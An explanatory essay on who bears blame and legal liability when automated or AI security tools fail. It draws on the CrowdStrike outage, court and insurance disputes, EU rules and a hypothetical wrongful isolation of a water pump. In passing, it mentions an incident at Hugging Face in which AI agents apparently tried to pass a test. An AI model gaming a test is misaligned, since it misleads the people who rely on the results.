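Even when responsibility is widely shared, blame may fall on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the technology and the companies behind it.

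One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Operators believed the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling, while more than a hundred alarms sounded within minutes. The official inquiry called the operators' actions the major factor, but also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

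A self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg after warning its safety driver far too late, and responsibility for her death is harder to judge. The driver had almost no control in the last second but a good deal in the minutes before it, and investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber, which ran the test, for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

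The moral crumple zone therefore describes where blame tends to fall, and we need separate evidence to judge whether the person deserves it. Elish also drew on a few well-known accidents, which can't show how often this happens. Blame does not always fall on an individual. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, the companies involved blamed each other rather than a technician, partly because no airline technician had approved the update.

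An approval step changes this by recording the name of the person who approved the action. An analyst who approved a wrong action in four seconds looks careless in that record, even if their employer had left them only 15 seconds for each alarm.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a person pressing a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

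- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts relevant to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

A security tool that ignores whether a pump supplies a hospital fails the tracking condition, even if an analyst approves every action. A tool that acts without approval could meet both conditions if an engineer who understood the plant set its limits. A human in the loop is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for meaningful control.

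Critics object that the conditions are too vague to test. When an analyst wants to contain the intruder and an operator wants to keep the water flowing, the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons take priority. The tracing condition may also be too strict. If nobody fully understands a model, the condition seems to forbid using it, even though it might stop more attacks than a well understood one. An owner can make the idea more practical by listing which facts must block an action, such as a low reservoir, and testing whether they do.

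### What failed in the CrowdStrike outage

An automated security update, not an AI judgement, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for attacks, and sends it new detection rules between full software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "behavioral heuristics", separate from the AI models in the same product. The computers failed because Falcon crashed while applying a rule, not because it mistook them for infected ones.

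In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon, its software on customers' computers, supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read the value from memory that didn't contain it, and crashed. Because Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

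CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the rule because it also assumed there would be 21 values. None of the 12 standard test cases could expose the error because they all accepted anything in the last field. The company also did not send such rules to a small group of computers before releasing them more widely.

The CrowdStrike update crashed more than eight million computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The cancellations affected 1.4 million Delta passengers. Fortune (2024) reports that the crash hit 37,000 of Delta's computers and that the airline put its losses at $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra costs. Delta saved $50 million on fuel, which reduced the total to about $500 million.

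CrowdStrike had nearly all the control over the release. It let customers choose where and when to install such rules only afterwards. Responsibility for the recovery is less clear, because other airlines recovered faster than Delta. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta's chief executive replied that the airline depended more on Windows than its competitors did, and that CrowdStrike had offered only free advice, according to another Fortune report (2024). The US government investigated the slow recovery and has since closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

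A utility could face the same argument. The vendor may be to blame for the crash, but if the water is still off five days later, customers can reasonably ask why the utility could not run the plant without that vendor's software.

### Negligence and contract caps in the United States

In the United States, someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss. A business suing its supplier often faces two more obstacles. Many states have an economic loss rule, which generally leaves purely financial losses between contracting companies to contract law. The contract itself usually caps damages and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike relied on both when it asked a Georgia court to dismiss Delta's lawsuit, according to NBC Philadelphia.

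In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and courts in many states, including Georgia, are reluctant to let a contract excuse it. Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. The trespass claim depends on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates.

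Reports of the ruling differ on Delta's fraud claim. CRN lists it as dismissed, while a Reuters report carried by KSL says a narrower claim about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" survived. Both accounts can be correct if the judge rejected only the allegations about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022, as CRN's quotations suggest. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

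The ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that a Georgia judge can dismiss a case at this stage only if certain that no claim could succeed. Judge Ellerbe was also unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments for avoiding the economic loss rule. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, which is less than 2% of Delta's loss.

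In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. No judgment or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Other people who lost money have had less success against the vendor. In June 2025, a federal court dismissed airline passengers' claims because federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025), and an appeal court upheld the decision in May 2026. *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that investors also failed, because they hadn't adequately alleged that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless. But Delta's passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta, as *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports.

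Delta is therefore fully accountable to its customers but may recover very little from the vendor. A water company could be in the same position unless it negotiates a higher liability cap before buying the software, which small utilities can rarely do.

The outage had still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million by April 2026, after insurance, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, together with the later quarterly report.

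### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for some of the losses that a contract cap leaves with the owner. United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights in the same outage. It had to bear the first $50 million of losses itself, and its cyber insurance covered up to $200 million beyond that. United put its covered loss at $113.7 million. Seven insurers paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United and Homesite sued each other in July 2026.

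United and Homesite disagree mainly about $20.4 million that United spent on stranded passengers, including meals, hotels and travel credits. United argues that federal rules required these payments. Homesite argues that United hasn't identified any such law, that United called the travel credits "gestures of goodwill", and that it didn't get the insurers' written consent (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties.

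The size of the disputed sum matters because insurers covered the loss in layers. Homesite pays only after the insurers below it have paid $45 million, which happens when the total loss reaches $95 million. Without the passenger payments, United's loss would be about $93.2 million, and Homesite would owe nothing.

A utility that hands out bottled water after a mistaken shutdown could have a similar dispute. The owner should check beforehand whether its insurance policy covers failures that no attacker caused and payments the law does not require. Cyber policies also commonly exclude physical injury, which may be the most serious harm from a failed water supply.

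### Managers' duties and incident reports under NIS2

In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires senior managers to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations in energy, transport, drinking water and other essential services. EU countries must ensure that managers can be held liable if the organisation breaches its security duties, but national law determines how. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting those laws.

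A board that lets an AI system isolate controllers is therefore approving a security measure, and can't leave the whole matter to its technicians. This doesn't make managers liable for every mistaken isolation. The case against them would be stronger if they had never asked about mistaken isolations, or had ignored a warning that one analyst was covering too many alarms.

An outside SOC provider may have its own NIS2 duties, since the directive covers managed security services. Hiring one doesn't remove the infrastructure owner's duties, which include managing risks from suppliers.

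After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause. Under the directive's definition, an event that compromises the availability of a service is an incident even if there was no attacker, so a mistaken isolation that seriously disrupts the water supply counts.

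When the AI misses an attack, it is harder to tell when the 24-hour reporting deadline starts. If the AI dismisses an alarm in March and an analyst finds the intruder in June, the 24 hours probably start in June, when somebody at the organisation becomes aware of the attack. A poor filter can therefore delay the report by months without causing the organisation to miss the deadline, although the organisation may still have breached its duty to manage the risk.

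The maximum fine for an essential organisation must be at least €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines punish poor security but don't compensate anyone who became ill.

### Whom the new EU product liability rules protect

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't use a contract with the utility to limit what it owes that person.

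| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A resident falls ill from contaminated water | Yes |
| A pressure surge wrecks a resident's boiler | Yes |
| A resident loses private data | Yes, if the defect destroyed or corrupted it |
| The water company loses revenue or has to replace a pump | No |
| A factory has to close for a day | No |
| A passenger misses a flight but suffers no injury or damage | No |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover pure financial loss. A European airline that suffered an outage like Delta's would still have to rely on its contract and on national law.

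A court can presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctions in normal use, which would cover an update that crashes every computer. A defect is harder to prove when a product misses an attack, because no detector catches everything and a single miss doesn't show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the product was defective, the attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

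Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe on the day of sale if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. Products already on the market remain under the older rules unless an update changes them so substantially that they count as new.

If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This gives vendors a reason to preserve their models' records.

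A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and businesses whose claims depend on proving fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A water company that claims a vendor's carelessness caused an AI tool to isolate a system wrongly must therefore prove its case under national rules.

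### Cases about an AI system's own judgement

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI system's wrong decision about a cyberattack. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) discusses an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, but that incident involved agents trying to pass a test, not a defensive system that misjudged an alarm.

The closest cases concern physical security. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. Staff followed, searched or accused some of them. According to the regulator, the chain hadn't tested the system's accuracy or properly trained staff about false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The regulator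 pursued the company that deployed the system, not the employees who acted on its alerts.

In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a teenager's bag of crisps as a weapon. Security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer. Police then handcuffed the student. The vendor, Omnilert, said its system had worked as intended because it sent the image for human review. The reviewers made the right decision, but the school had no reliable way to pass it on. A SOC could make the same mistake if an analyst dismissed an alarm and nobody told the control room.

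### A tired analyst and a wrong isolation

Suppose an EU water utility pays an outside provider to monitor its systems at night. At 3:40 in the morning, an AI agent recommends isolating the controller that runs the main supply pump, because someone has logged in from an unfamiliar address and changed a setting. The analyst's screen shows 94% confidence and a short reason, but not the maintenance calendar, which lists a contractor's visit. The analyst, who has been working alone for eleven hours, approves the recommendation after four seconds.

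The controller loses contact with the tank-level sensor and stops the pump, as its engineers intended. Pressure falls, dirty groundwater enters the mains, and forty people become ill, although no one has attacked the system.

The water works bears the largest share of responsibility. It allowed a remote analyst to stop the main pump without calling the control room, whose operator knew about the contractor. It also had no backup to maintain pressure. Its managers share responsibility if they approved this arrangement without asking what a mistaken isolation would do.

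The SOC provider is also substantially responsible, because it scheduled one person for a long night shift and gave them the power to stop a pump. The vendor's share of the responsibility could be large if it knew that its confidence scores were too high on industrial networks and didn't warn customers. That share would be much smaller if the vendor had clearly advised against using the agent on controllers.

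The analyst deserves a small share of the blame, because they could have refused or asked for help. But nobody can check a login, a controller and a calendar in four seconds, and the analyst didn't choose the shift or the screen, or decide that one click could stop the supply. Their share would be larger if a maintenance notice had been visible, or if they had ignored a workable rule to phone the operator first.

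The law would divide the costs differently. The residents could claim against the vendor if the agent was defective and the new product rules covered it. The analyst's approval wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed them, though the vendor might seek a contribution from the water works or the provider. The residents might also sue those two for negligence under national law. An employer is normally liable to outsiders for an employee's ordinary carelessness, so the analyst probably wouldn't have to pay personally. The water works would have to recover its own losses through its contracts. Its 24-hour reporting period under NIS2 would begin once it knew of the disruption.

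SiliconANGLE's analysts propose settling in advance who can act, who can stop the action, who can prove what happened and who pays. Investigators of this accident would need the following records:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The original alarm, login and controller data | Whether the evidence justified suspicion |
| The model's version, settings, input and output | What the agent did, and whether someone had changed its threshold |
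| Test results and earlier mistakes | Whether the vendor or owner knew of the weakness |
| A copy of the analyst's screen | Whether the contractor's visit was visible |
| The times of the recommendation, approval and isolation, and the evidence opened | Whether the analyst checked anything |
| The roster, the alarm count and any complaints about workload | Whether the analyst had a fair chance to check |
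| The permission to isolate controllers and the risk assessment behind it | Who gave the agent and the analyst this power |
| The contracts and the vendor's instructions | Who had agreed to do what, and who pays |
| Calls to the control room and attempts to reconnect | Whether a faster reversal would have prevented the illness |
| Pump, pressure and water-quality readings | Whether the isolation caused the contamination |

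The agent's exact input and output need to be saved when it makes the decision, because a language model may give a different answer if investigators run it again later. Its written explanation is worth keeping mainly as evidence of what the analyst read.

Security software logs the analyst's click to the second, while a manager's decision to leave one person on shift may be recorded only in an old email. Investigators who rely only on the software's log will tend to blame the analyst. The water works should preserve the roster and the permissions along with the log, and its contracts should guarantee access to records held by the vendor or the SOC provider.
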